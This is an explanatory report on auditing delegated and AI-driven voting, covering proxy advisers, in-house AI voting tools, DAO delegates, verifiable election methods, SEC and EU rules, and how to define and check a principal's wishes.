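# Auditing automated voting systems: how to check that delegated ballots reflect the wishes of the people they are cast for

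## What a delegated ballot is and where it can go wrong

A delegated ballot is a vote that someone other than its owner decides or casts. The practice is much older than computing. Shareholders who do not attend a company's annual meeting appoint a proxy to vote their shares, and members of unions and parties send delegates to vote for them. Software now does some of this work by reading proposals, recommending a choice and, in some settings, submitting the vote. Auditing such a system means checking that the votes match what the people they were cast for wanted, and that the reported result follows from those votes.

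The *principal* is the person or body for whom the vote is cast. The *voting agent* is software that decides how to vote, or casts the vote, for a principal, and the *operator* is the firm or group that builds or runs that software. The *mandate* is the record of instructions and preferences that the voting agent should follow, and can range from one sentence to a policy manual. A principal may write a new mandate for each vote or give a *standing instruction*, which applies to every later vote until the principal withdraws it.

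### Where software advises and where it votes

Shareholder voting offers the best-documented cases. An asset manager may hold shares in thousands of companies, and it votes them for its clients under a legal duty to act in their interest. Many managers hire proxy advisers, firms that research the proposals and recommend votes. Mondaq (2026) cites estimates that two of them, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, hold roughly 90% of the market. These firms started with research and later began handling the mechanics of voting too, according to *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a speech Daly (2026) gave as head of the investment-management division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Managers therefore often got advice and vote casting from the same firm. An auditor has to assess the two services separately, because a person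 can refuse advice, but nobody reviews the output of vote-casting software before it becomes a ballot.

JPMorgan's asset-management arm announced in January 2026 that it had stopped relying on outside proxy advisers for US votes and had built an in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ. According to the internal memo quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* (2026), the tool aggregates and analyses the firm's own data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) adds that Proxy IQ gives recommendations to portfolio managers, the staff who run the funds. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* said the platform would also "manage votes".

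Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), people are still responsible for voting decisions. A proxy administrator works with stewardship specialists and portfolio teams, and for US companies they consult only in-house research. An outside voting service then administers the instructions. This suggests that Proxy IQ advises rather than decides. In practice, though, it may effectively decide some votes, since a manager with a long list of meetings can fall into accepting whatever it recommends. The rate at which staff depart from its recommendations would show how often this happens. The bank's clients are the principals, but a committee of the bank's own officers approves the guidelines that govern their votes.

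Wells Fargo made a similar break with ISS the same month. Its wealth-management arm now directs votes under its own custom policy for client assets over which it has both investment discretion and voting authority, according to Wells Fargo (2026). The same announcement says a platform from the financial-technology company Broadridge supports the administration and processes the votes. A Broadridge executive calls the product a "custom policy engine" and credits it with both research and vote execution. The announcement does not mention AI, and the description fits a program that applies written rules to each proposal. Romanek points out in *Second Institutional Investor Stops Using Proxy Advisors* that Wells Fargo's mutual funds fall outside the arrangement because another firm, Allspring, manages and votes them.

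Ballots can be cast automatically without a model. In September 2025 SEC staff issued a letter clearing a programme in which individual Exxon Mobil shareholders give a standing instruction to vote their shares with the board's recommendations at every meeting. Hunter (2026) reports in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* that Goldman Sachs and Tesla received similar letters in September 2026, and that Tesla's covers any company that runs its programme the same way. The companies want to raise turnout among retail investors, who cast ballots at a rate of about 30%, against roughly 77% for institutions. Shareholders who enrol in Exxon's programme can always override the instruction by voting themselves, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Skadden Discusses SEC Grant of No-Action Relief for Retail Voting Program*. Few people used these programmes in the 2026 season.

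Daly was warier about AI. He said investment advisers may use it to help them decide, but models that both make and execute recommendations should not replace human judgment. NDTV Profit's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI For Proxy Votes* reports this as his own view, not the agency's. The two positions can be reconciled, because a shareholder who has signed up to follow the board knows her vote as soon as the board publishes its recommendation, while one whose agent judges each proposal does not know hers until the agent has voted, and perhaps not even then. Mondaq also notes that Glass Lewis, which has a commercial interest in the question, regards "completely AI-driven" voting services as unproven.

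Online groups have gone further towards letting the agent vote, at least in their plans. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members govern shared funds or software through votes recorded on a blockchain. Voting power usually comes from the digital tokens a member holds, and members can lend that power to a delegate. The delegate can be a program. ForkLog lists voting as a delegate among the actions open to AI agents in these groups, along with signing transactions and submitting proposals. The usual argument for AI delegates is that turnout is low. Most token holders do not read the proposals, so a small, active minority decides for them.

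The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, plans to move in stages from AI that advises voters to AI that votes for them. Its researcher Lane Rettig announced AI "digital twins" that would learn a member's political and funding preferences and vote accordingly. Noda (2026) reports in *Who Governs the Bots?* that the twins would be trained on the member's stated preferences, her past votes, and her public messages on forums and chat channels. Early versions would be chatbots that explain proposals and give advice. Later versions would act as delegates, first for large groups of members and finally for each member individually. Rettig wants a human involved in critical decisions, such as large allocations of funds. Noda writes for a company that sells blockchain infrastructure, and the post is better evidence of NEAR's plans than of any working system.

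Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a more private version in February 2026. Each member would have a personal AI model, trained on her values, that would vote by default on the thousands of decisions a DAO can generate and bring only critical issues to her attention. The design, which Rodrigues (2026) summarises, relies on secure computing environments and on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The secrecy protects members from bribery and coercion, but an auditor could not simply read who voted how.

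The remaining setting is online deliberation. *Democratic Voting in DAOs* (Ford, 2026) describes liquid democracy as a form of continuous mass debate. Anyone may discuss and vote on any topic, and people delegate their votes on subjects they have no time to study. Pirate Party members used liquid democracy widely in policy debates for several years. Their delegates were human, and a principal could follow what they argued. A voting agent could advise its principal by summarising the debate, or act as the delegate and vote when the debate closes.

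### Five links from wish to count

An audit has to follow each vote through five stages. The *wish* is what the principal wants on the question, or would want if she considered it. The *mandate* is what she, or someone acting for her, has recorded. The *decision* is the option that the voting agent selects after processing the proposal and the mandate. The *ballot cast* is the vote that reaches the voting system, and the *ballot counted* is that vote's contribution to the reported total. In an advisory system such as Proxy IQ, a person makes the decision and the software only supplies information. With a digital twin of the final kind, the principal may have no part after the mandate.

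Election security specialists have worked on the later links for decades. They ask whether votes are *cast as intended* (the ballot contains the choice the voter made), *recorded as cast* (that ballot entered the ballot box unaltered) and *tallied as recorded* (the total is the correct sum of the ballots in the box). Paper ballots and recounts check parts of this. End-to-end verifiable systems are meant to let voters and outsiders check all of it without trusting the machine. Towns and universities have used these systems in real elections with human voters, and they could be adapted for voting agents.

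ElectionGuard, a software kit whose development Microsoft led, lets voters check how a machine handles their ballots. The town of Fulton, Wisconsin, used it in a primary in February 2020. The machine encrypts the voter's choice and prints a receipt with a number that corresponds to the encrypted ballot. The voter may then cast that ballot or spoil it. If she spoils it, she can later see it decrypted, compare it with her choice, and vote again on a fresh ballot. If she casts it, nobody decrypts it individually, but she can look for her number in the published file to check that her ballot was recorded. Anyone can then check the tally by adding up the encrypted ballots and comparing the sum with the official totals.

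The spoiling step works because the machine must commit to an encryption before it has any information about which ballots voters will challenge. Suppose it alters a fraction *p* of all ballots, and voters challenge *k* ballots at random. The chance that every challenged ballot is unaltered is (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 5% of ballots altered and 60 challenges, that is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the voters would very probably detect the cheating. Each challenge relies on the voter's knowledge of what she chose, which cryptography cannot supply.

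A principal who votes through an agent may not know how her ballot should be marked. Suppose she spoils the ballot to test it, and it decrypts to "yes". The agent's log also has "yes", so the ballot passes, even if she would have voted no after a minute's thought. She may never have seen the question. "Intended" then means what the agent selected, and all three checks can succeed on a vote that its owner would reject. The checks cover only the path from the decision to the total. The wish, the mandate, and the step in which software turns the mandate into a decision need separate checks.

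Ford argues that the field should also study how voters decide, not only whether votes are correctly cast and counted. His concern is well-informed human voters, but the gap he points to is wider when the voter is a program, and harder to close with the old tools. Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, separates deterministic rules, which always give the same output for the same input, from judgments whose outcome nobody can predict in this way. Counting a majority follows a deterministic rule, so anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer, but an AI agent's reading of a proposal is a judgment, and running the agent again may not reproduce its vote.

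### A motion carried by 5,400 to 4,600

In an invented example, an organisation has 10,000 members, each with one vote and a voting agent that casts it, and a simple majority decides. The organisation reports that all 10,000 ballots came in and that a motion to raise the annual membership fee carried by 5,400 to 4,600. The margin is 800 votes, and each ballot that moves from yes to no narrows it by two. The true result is therefore a tie if 400 of the yes votes should have been no, and a defeat if 401 should have been, which is about 4% of all ballots. Each of the failures below could produce the same reported result.

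Faults are easiest to find in the count. Suppose 10,000 ballots are cast, 4,900 yes and 5,100 no, and the tallying program reads one batch of 1,000 with its columns reversed. The batch's 250 yes and 750 no votes enter the total as 750 yes and 250 no, so the program reports a yes win of 5,400 to 4,600. Turnout still comes to 10,000, so the summary looks normal, but anyone who recounts the ballots will find the error.

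A fault at the ballot-cast link occurs one step earlier. Suppose an agent decides to vote no, and the program that submits its vote sends "option 2", but since the last update, option 2 on the ballot form has meant yes. A recount would confirm the wrong vote because that is the vote the system received. To catch the error, an auditor has to compare the agent's decision with its ballot.

A failure at the decision link means that the software chooses the wrong vote, even though it casts that vote correctly. For example, a member's mandate is to keep costs down, and the motion reads "to repeal the limit on the annual fee". Her agent mistakes the repeal for a fee cut and votes yes. Human voters misread ballots too, but they do so separately, and some wrongly vote yes while others wrongly vote no. If the members' agents all run on the same model, the same misreading may affect every member with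 a similar mandate, so a single mistake could produce 401 wrong ballots. Gary Gensler, a former chair of the SEC, warned of a similar risk in finance, where many firms could come to depend on a few AI providers that draw on the same data.

The mandate can be wrong even when every later step works. For example, a member opposes any rise in the fee, but the sign-up form offers only one standing instruction, to follow the committee's recommendation. She ticks it because she wants her vote to count. The committee recommends yes, so her agent votes for the rise. The retail shareholder programmes work this way. The investor James McRitchie, whom Hunter quotes, called the approved design "blatantly one-sided" and argued that shareholders should be able to set instructions around their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. SEC staff have since confirmed that companies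 need not offer an instruction to vote against the board.

The wish itself can fail in two ways. First, it may belong to somebody else. Idena, a blockchain network that Ford discusses, tried to guarantee one vote per person by having account holders solve puzzles together in short, timed online sessions. The puzzles seem to have kept automated accounts out, but between 2019 and 2022 the network came increasingly under the control of pools that paid real people to act as puppets for interests other than their own. In the fee vote, an operator could get the same effect by paying members to enrol with a mandate of the operator's choosing. Second, there may be no wish to find. Suppose 900 members have never thought about the fee, and their agents all voted yes based on a few general remarks about supporting the organisation. An auditor can ask those members how they would have voted, but many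 of them will be making up their minds as they answer.

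## Who checks delegated votes now

For most delegated votes, somebody confirms that the representative has authority to vote and somebody certifies the count, but few people compare the votes with what the people represented wanted. The rules on checking are most extensive for US investment advisers, the firms that manage and vote other people's shares, but even there the usual check is of the adviser's procedures rather than of whether its votes matched its clients' wishes.

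### Investment advisers in the United States

An adviser that votes for a client is a fiduciary and must put the client's interest ahead of its own. The SEC's 2003 proxy voting rule requires the adviser to adopt written policies reasonably designed to ensure that it votes in clients' best interest, including when its interests conflict with theirs. It must describe the policies to clients and tell them how to find out how it voted. It must also keep records that let the SEC confirm compliance, according to Seward & Kissel's *Revisiting RIA Proxy Voting Responsibilities*. The adviser has to understand the client's objectives, but it does not have to ask how the client would have voted. For a mutual fund, the client is the fund itself. The fund's board sets the scope of the adviser's voting authority, and savers who invest in the fund may have no say.

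The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019) is the closest thing to an audit procedure. Proxy advisers' voting platforms often fill in ("pre-populate") a manager's votes before the deadline. The SEC suggested that managers check a sample of these votes before the platform submits them. It also suggested sampling past votes during the annual compliance review, especially votes on mergers and other matters that need company-specific analysis. Contested proposals and proposals that the manager's policy does not cover may deserve closer study. The sampling is optional, but at least once a year a manager must review and document whether its voting policies are adequate and whether it has put them into effect.

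The advice to concentrate on mergers matters because a random sample of all votes can easily miss them. Suppose a manager votes on 30,000 proposals a year, 50 of which are mergers, and its compliance staff check 100 votes at random. There is about an 85% chance that the sample contains no merger votes, so the manager could vote wrongly on every merger and still pass. Drawing 20 votes from the 50 mergers would take a fifth as many checks and would reveal the failure.

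Even a well-chosen sample shows only whether the votes follow the manager's own policy. Software limits the check further. Fortune's *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026) argues that AI moves judgment to an earlier stage, into training data, model design, the weighting of variables and the rules for overrides. A reviewer of finished votes sees only the effects of those choices. In-house tools such as JPMorgan's Proxy IQ add another difficulty, because a manager that samples their output is checking its own work rather than an outside firm's.

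The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2020) distinguished pre-population, in which a platform fills in votes, from *automated voting*, in which it also submits them. A company may reply publicly to a proxy adviser's recommendation after the platform has filled in the votes but before the deadline. If the reply came early enough and could reasonably be expected to affect the decision, the manager would probably have to consider it before voting. The SEC also advised managers to consider telling clients how much they used automated voting, and when. It was concerned, too, that the platform has access to its clients' voting intentions before anyone else does, so managers should check whether their contracts allow it to exploit or share that information.

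The SEC rescinded that supplement in July 2022 as part of a broader rollback of its 2020 rules on proxy advisers, the Center On Executive Compensation reported. A federal appeals court set aside part of the 2022 decision two years later, but the case concerned conditions on the proxy advisers, so the guidance to their clients appears to remain withdrawn. This is a loss for anyone auditing a voting agent, because the supplement dealt directly with votes that no person reviews before they are cast. Investment advisers still have a general duty to disclose material facts to clients, and heavy use of automated voting may well be one.

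Outsiders get their best view of fund votes from Form N-PX. Mutual funds and exchange-traded funds file it with the SEC by the end of August, listing how they voted on each proposal in the twelve months to June. A vote from early July can therefore take almost fourteen months to appear. Since 2024 the filings have been machine-readable, and large institutional managers have also had to report their votes on executive pay. Researchers can use the filings to measure how often a fund follows its published policy or sides with a company's board. But funds do not have to give a reason for a vote or say whether a person or a program made the choice.

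### What survived the executive order

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 on proxy advisers did not repeal any of these rules. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Addressing Proxy Advisors and Shareholder Proposals* explains that he told the SEC to review its rules and guidance on proxy advisers and to consider revising or rescinding any that conflicted with the order's aims. On 2 December 2026, the SEC published its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, which has the same title as the rescinded 2020 document. The new supplement adds to the 2019 guidance and relies on it throughout. National Law Review's *SEC Supplements Proxy Voting Guidance for Investment Advisers* concludes that the governing framework has not changed. The fiduciary duty, the 2003 rule and the 2019 guidance on sampling therefore still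 stand. Form N-PX also rests on SEC rules, and the president could not end it by executive order.

The new guidance may nevertheless reduce the number of votes that need checking. An adviser and its client can agree that the adviser will not vote, or will only abstain. They can also choose *mirror voting*, in which the adviser splits its votes in the same proportions as other shareholders, or *pass-through voting*, in which the fund's investors decide. Newsfile's *SEC Publishes Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities for Investment Advisers* (2026) quotes SEC chairman Paul Atkins as saying it was "time to break with the status quo" of voting every share. Some managers, including State Street, already offer pass-through voting, according to Bloomberg's *SEC urges BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street to advise clients on proxy votes* (2026). Abstentions can still help a company reach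 the minimum attendance its meeting needs. The SEC cites research by Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, who found that about 3% of meetings would fall short of that minimum if index funds did not attend.

Mirror voting is easy to verify. If the other shareholders split 54 to 46, the fund's shares must split the same way, and anyone with the totals can check. But the fund also copies any errors in the votes it mirrors. If a shared model has misread a proposal for hundreds of other investors, the mirrored shares enlarge the apparent majority without adding any independent judgment. An auditor should exclude the mirrored shares before assessing whether errors could have changed the result.

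### What the SEC's officials have said about AI

Brian Daly's speech of January 2026 remains the most direct comment on AI voting from a senior SEC official. ESG Dive noted that he gave it a day after JPMorgan announced its switch to AI. Daly imagined an agent that could read hundreds of proxy statements, assess them against an adviser's "expressed values" and recommend votes at almost no cost. He said such agents would need training and somebody would have to review their output. Advisers would also have to think about transparency, auditability and their fiduciary duties. In his view, AI used properly would enhance human judgment rather than replace it.

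Bloomberg Law reports that Daly warned specifically about models that execute their own recommendations, but his prepared text is less firm. In it, he welcomes "agentic AI", meaning software that can take actions, and draws no explicit line between recommending a vote and submitting it. He also doesn't specify who should do the auditing or what standard the auditor should apply. Dechert's *SEC's Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026) reports that he urged advisers again in July to reassess their practices, but a speech does not oblige them to do so.

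Daly offered a useful test for human reviewers. He asked whether clients should worry when an adviser's votes on non-routine matters are nearly identical to a proxy adviser's standard positions. Many advisers treat those positions as their default, he said, and overriding a default takes effort. Asaro, Altman and Daniel, in *SEC Investment Management Director Questions ‘Vote-All’ Proxy Practices*, advise firms to check whether recommendations are really used as inputs, and to back any use of AI with human oversight and documentation. Daly's comparison would also work for a voting agent, but a close match could mean either that the agent has learned the adviser's policy well or that staff have stopped reading its recommendations.

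Lockstep voting could also have legal consequences. US law requires investors who act as a group to make additional disclosures once their combined stake is large enough. The executive order asked the SEC to examine whether advisers who follow the same proxy adviser might form such a group. Asaro and colleagues doubt it, because investors who do not know of one another can hardly be acting together. Managers who rely on the same AI model would have the same defence. Their shared dependence still matters for an audit, however, whether or not they know about it.

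Seward & Kissel conclude that an adviser keeps its fiduciary obligations whether it relies on employees, a proxy adviser or AI. Atkins made the same point about proxy advisers in December, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). An adviser therefore cannot blame the software for a bad vote, but someone has to discover the vote before the adviser can be held responsible for it.

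### Standing instructions to follow the board

The retail programmes at Exxon Mobil, Goldman Sachs and Tesla depend on a different kind of approval, the SEC no-action letter. In it, SEC staff say they will not recommend enforcement if the company runs its plan as described. They judge the design in advance and do not inspect the votes afterwards. The Tesla letter also covers matching programmes at other companies, so later adopters need not submit their plans. Under Tesla's design, shareholders can enrol at any time, and the company envisages online "hubs" where they could sign up for several companies' programmes together.

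A shareholder in these programmes may enrol once and never read another proposal, so the standing instruction may no longer reflect what they want. Exxon's plan reminds shareholders each year of their instruction and their right to withdraw it, which leaves them to check whether it still matches their wishes. At the meeting, an inspector of election appointed by the company examines the proxies and certifies the count. The inspector can confirm that an instruction was valid and that the vote matched the board's recommendation, but isn't responsible for checking whether the shareholder still agrees.

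Goldman's 2025 vote on executive pay shows why the design of the instruction matters. Hunter reports that holders of roughly a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for the bank's two top executives, and that about a quarter of the shares were not voted. About 25% of all shares were therefore voted against the bonuses and 50% for them. If all the unvoted shares had been voted with the board, opposition would have fallen from 33% to 25% of the vote without anyone changing their mind. The real effect would be smaller, because individuals own only about 30% of Goldman's shares and some of them already vote. But the bank also plans to promote the programme to employees and former partners, who together hold more than 7.6% of the stock.

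James McRitchie objects that the approved design is one-sided. Supporters reply that the programmes are voluntary and bring in people who would otherwise not vote. They can also point out that individuals who do vote tend to side with management. That is reasonable evidence for offering a pro-board instruction, but weaker evidence of what non-voters want, since they may differ from voters. Raising turnout is also not a reason for a company to offer only one instruction.

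The staff guidance of 8 October 2026 does not require companies to offer alternatives to following the board, but it allows a programme, with some caveats, to let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations. A company that did this would partly meet McRitchie's objection. The option might also allow shareholders to use voting agents, if they could name an AI service as the third party, though Hunter does not report that the staff considered this.

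Another proposed rule, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), published in September, would give companies more discretion over the proxies they receive. A company could vote them as it chose on more of the shareholder proposals that come before a meeting but do not appear in its proxy materials. Shareholders could opt out for their own shares. If a shareholder did not, an auditor would have no instruction on the question to check her vote against.

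### Confirmation rights and the AI Act in Europe

European law gives shareholders a check that most delegated voters lack. Under the revised Shareholder Rights Directive of 2017, anyone who votes electronically must receive confirmation that the vote arrived. After the meeting, the shareholder can ask for confirmation that the company validly recorded and counted it. National law may set a deadline of up to three months for the request. The shareholder can also name a third party to receive the confirmation, so an auditor with the consent of a few hundred principals could collect their confirmations and compare them with the voting agent's log. This would extend the right beyond established practice, and it would check only the path from the ballot to the count. A person who invests through a fund usually cannot use the right, because the fund is the shareholder.

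The directive also requires proxy advisers to publish the main features of their methods and models every year. Asset managers must disclose how they voted or explain why they have not. These disclosures help a client choose a manager, but no authority has to check whether the votes match the client's wishes.

The EU's AI Act probably does not fill the gap for shareholder and DAO votes. It sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. Shareholders elect directors, so the word "election" could cover some of their votes. But the Act's preamble ties this category to democracy and the right to vote under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so a court would most likely read it as covering only public elections.

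An app that recommended candidates to citizens would be a stronger case. A recommendation is meant to affect a choice, and the user sees it directly, although the developer might argue that the app only reflects the user's own views. Software that cast a citizen's ballot for her would be harder to describe as influencing her behaviour, though it could still influence the outcome. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. This exemption excludes systems that profile people, so a digital twin built from someone's messages and past votes would not qualify.

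High-risk status would bring duties on record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Providers in this category assess their own compliance, without outside approval. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July, delayed them until 2 December 2027. The Act therefore gives auditors of delegated votes little help today, and later it may help only with public elections.

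### Public records in DAOs

A DAO can publish more about its votes than any fund does. When members vote directly on a blockchain, anyone can see which address voted, the option it chose and the number of tokens behind it. The blockchain also records which addresses have delegated their voting power, and to whom. Many DAOs avoid transaction fees by voting through an outside service, where each vote is usually a digitally signed message that anyone can verify. A member can look up her delegate's votes within minutes.

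Nobody has a standing duty to check delegated votes. Members, journalists and analytics sites review the records when they have a reason to, and some DAOs that pay their delegates also review them regularly. MakerDAO, which ran a large lending system, based pay on how often delegates voted and whether they explained their votes. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has used a similar scheme. Voting agents would do very well on these measures because a program can vote every time and write a reason for each vote. But the measures don't show whether the people who delegated their votes agree with how they were cast.

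The records also don't always show who controls an address. One person may control many addresses, an address may belong to a company, and an observer may be unable to tell whether a delegate's address is controlled by a person or a program. Members rarely attach instructions when they lend their voting power, so an auditor usually has nothing to compare with the delegate's vote. Under the kind of secret voting Vitalik Buterin proposed, an auditor would need cryptographic evidence instead of a public list.

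### Human proxies in public elections

In public elections, delegated votes are cast by people. In Britain, a voter who cannot reach the polling station may appoint a proxy to vote for her. Officials check that the appointment is valid, and the proxy must show identification at the polling station. By law, one proxy may represent two people, or up to four if the additional ones are overseas voters or members of the armed forces. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, accepts proxy voting only under very strict rules and with a limit on how many voters one person can represent.

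These checks end at the voting booth. The proxy marks the ballot alone, and nobody verifies that the mark matches the voter's instruction. The voter would learn that the proxy had ignored her instruction only by chance, for example if the candidate she had named received no votes. British ballot papers carry numbers that could link a paper to a voter, but tracing one requires a court order, which courts reserve for serious disputes.

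Ballot secrecy makes it hard to check whether a proxy voted as instructed. If a proxy could take home proof of his vote, the voter could check it, but so could anyone who had bribed or threatened the proxy. Election law therefore tolerates some undetected disobedience to protect everyone else, and reduces the damage by limiting how many votes one proxy controls. A voting agent that serves a million people has no such limit, so an undetected fault in it could do far more harm than one dishonest proxy. Before letting software cast citizens' ballots, a country would need a way to check the agent without exposing individual votes.

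### Choosing a checker

Four parties could take on the work that is missing in these settings. Each has something the others lack.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Knows her own wishes; seldom sees how the agent works | Complete | Strong on a vote she cares about, weak on the hundredth routine one |
| Operator | Has the software, the logs and the mandates | None | Wants to find faults, and wants few people to hear of them |
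| Hired auditor | Sees whatever the contract allows | Depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the auditor | Fees and repeat business, balanced by reputation |
| Regulator | Can compel disclosure, sometimes only after a court fight | High towards the operator, lower towards the government | Legal duty and political priorities, with limited staff |

Only the members who delegate their votes can say what they wanted, so any serious audit has to question some of them. But members can't do the whole audit themselves, because they rarely review what their agents do and each sees only their own vote. A fault that affects 4% of members will look to each of them like an isolated error.

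Regulators can examine votes across a firm's clients, but getting the data may be slow. The SEC sued the proxy adviser ISS in 2026, and in November a district court ordered the firm to hand over voting data and client identities for each vote, Bloomberg reports. An auditor of a voting agent would want the same kind of data. The case also shows how politics can shape a regulator's priorities, since the administration has campaigned against environmental and social activism in shareholder votes and ISS is one of its targets. Routine inspections are less targeted but infrequent. In the early 2020s the SEC examined roughly one in seven registered advisers each year, and proxy voting was one of many subjects its examiners might raise.

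Operators have started to write their own tests. *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the makers of a tool called Proxywise AI, describes auditability as a core output. The tool can produce reports that set out its recommendations, reasons and key evidence, and it reserves human judgment mostly for the hardest tenth of cases. Glass Lewis' *AI and the Fiduciary Test* (2026) gives asset managers five questions to put to AI suppliers, including what governs the underlying data and what the human reviewer actually does. The questions are good, but Glass Lewis sells proxy services and benefits if customers judge its rivals by a test it wrote. Reports like Proxywise's would save an auditor time if the auditor could also see what the operator had left out.

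A hired auditor can combine technical access with some independence from the operator. The operator is the most likely client, because it has the money and controls the system. An auditor who reports too many wrong votes may therefore lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor. The operator can also limit the audit, for instance to whether the software ran without errors, and then advertise that it passed. Audits of company accounts involve the same conflict of interest. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, US law gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors and restricted the other services an auditor may sell to the same client.

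Experimental evidence suggests that the way auditors are paid matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. Many auditors reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a second team repeat some readings. Auditors under the new terms were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

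The same design could work for voting agents, although pollution is easier to measure than a principal's wishes. In the organisation with 10,000 members and a disputed fee vote, an audit might cost $20,000. No member would pay that to check a single ballot, but charging each member $2 would cover it. The operator could collect the money, but a members' committee would draw the auditor at random from a list of qualified candidates, set the auditor's fee in advance and publish the full report. A second auditor would repeat part of the work.

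## Deciding what counts as the principal's wish

An auditor can't judge whether a yes vote in the log is right before deciding what it should match. Suppose a member of the organisation with the disputed fee gave her agent a written instruction two years ago to follow the committee's recommendations. The committee recommends raising the fee, so her instruction calls for a yes. She has since fallen out with the committee and would vote no today. If she read the accounts, she would learn that the clubhouse will close without the money, and would vote yes. But she is moving away in the spring and will never use the clubhouse again, so her own interests favour a no. Either vote meets two of these standards and breaches the other two.

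The auditor therefore has to choose the standard before seeing any votes. Otherwise the operator can defend almost any vote by appealing to whichever standard it meets, the member's instruction or her interests.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have argued over a similar choice for centuries. A representative who follows the *delegate model* votes as the people he represents would vote, while one who follows the *trustee model* votes as he believes their interests require, even if they disagree. Edmund Burke made the best-known case for the trustee model in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774 after the city elected him to Parliament. He told voters that a representative owes them his judgment and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

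*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites James Madison in explaining the delegate model. In Federalist No. 10, Madison described representative government as delegation to a small number of elected citizens, and warned that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". He is an awkward example of the delegate model, because he also hoped in that essay that representatives would "refine and enlarge" the public's views.

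Burke's argument applies only partly to software. He was defending a member of Parliament's duty to the whole country. In the passage reprinted in The Founders' Constitution, he tells Bristol that its member should not act on a local wish that plainly harms the rest of the community. A voting agent normally has a duty only to its principal. Bristol's voters also knew who represented them and could replace him at the next election, whereas a principal may never notice that her agent has overruled her.

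### The instruction and the vote she would cast today

The written instruction is the easiest standard to apply because the auditor needs only the instruction, the proposal and the vote. A vote is a breach if no reasonable reading of the instruction allows it. The retail shareholder programmes already work this way, with standing instructions that leave almost nothing to interpret. Neither the principal nor the operator can change the standard once the result is known.

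The weakness of relying on written instructions is that people are not very good at writing down what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) studied 267 Americans who chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would face similar pairs on their behalf. An agent given only the instructions matched 71% of the choices that people later made for themselves. An agent given only their 13 earlier choices matched 74%, and two earlier choices were enough to equal the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the choices, so much of the difficulty seems to be in putting preferences into words. These percentages may not carry over to voting. But the participants knew what kind of choice was coming and had money at stake, advantages that most members lack when they fill in a sign-up form.

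The auditor can ask the principal how she would vote today, before she learns how her agent voted. If her answer differs from the agent's vote, that counts as evidence of a breach. Most research on AI representatives uses some version of this standard, according to Fulay, Zhu and colleagues. Under it, nobody else has to judge whether the principal's opinions are wise. But answering takes her time, so an auditor can check only a sample of votes this way.

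Her answer may not be stable, either. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people divided a budget among four AI-safety priorities before and after a group discussion. Their own allocations moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 when they took part themselves. Some of that movement would probably have appeared if they had answered twice without a discussion. Whatever the cause, the auditor should ask her as close to the vote as possible and treat a single mismatch as weak evidence.

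A later complaint is even harder to interpret. HABERMOLT is a public website where AI agents write opinions and rank proposals for absent users, who can edit what their agents wrote. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, report that the platform has no way to distinguish a user who edits an opinion to correct a mistake from one who has changed her mind. Only a mistake counts against the agent. They suggest asking the user which it was, a simple step that any voting service could copy.

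### The vote after reading

Few principals study the proposals, so an agent that votes as they would today will reproduce many guesses. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, seek a better way to represent people who own shares through mutual funds. Pass-through voting lets these investors choose a voting policy for their shares, but only 2% of those eligible joined Vanguard's pilot, and each policy is a fixed bundle of positions. Another proposal is an investor assembly, in which about 150 randomly chosen shareholders would deliberate and write guidelines for the fund. The assembly would be well informed, but it would leave out nearly all shareholders and might miss their particular priorities.

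As an alternative, the paper proposes giving each investor an AI representative trained on her stated preferences. It would eventually predict how she would vote if she had far more time and knowledge to study the proposal. The political theorist Hélène Landemore helped write both this paper and the assembly proposal, and the paper treats the two approaches as possible complements.

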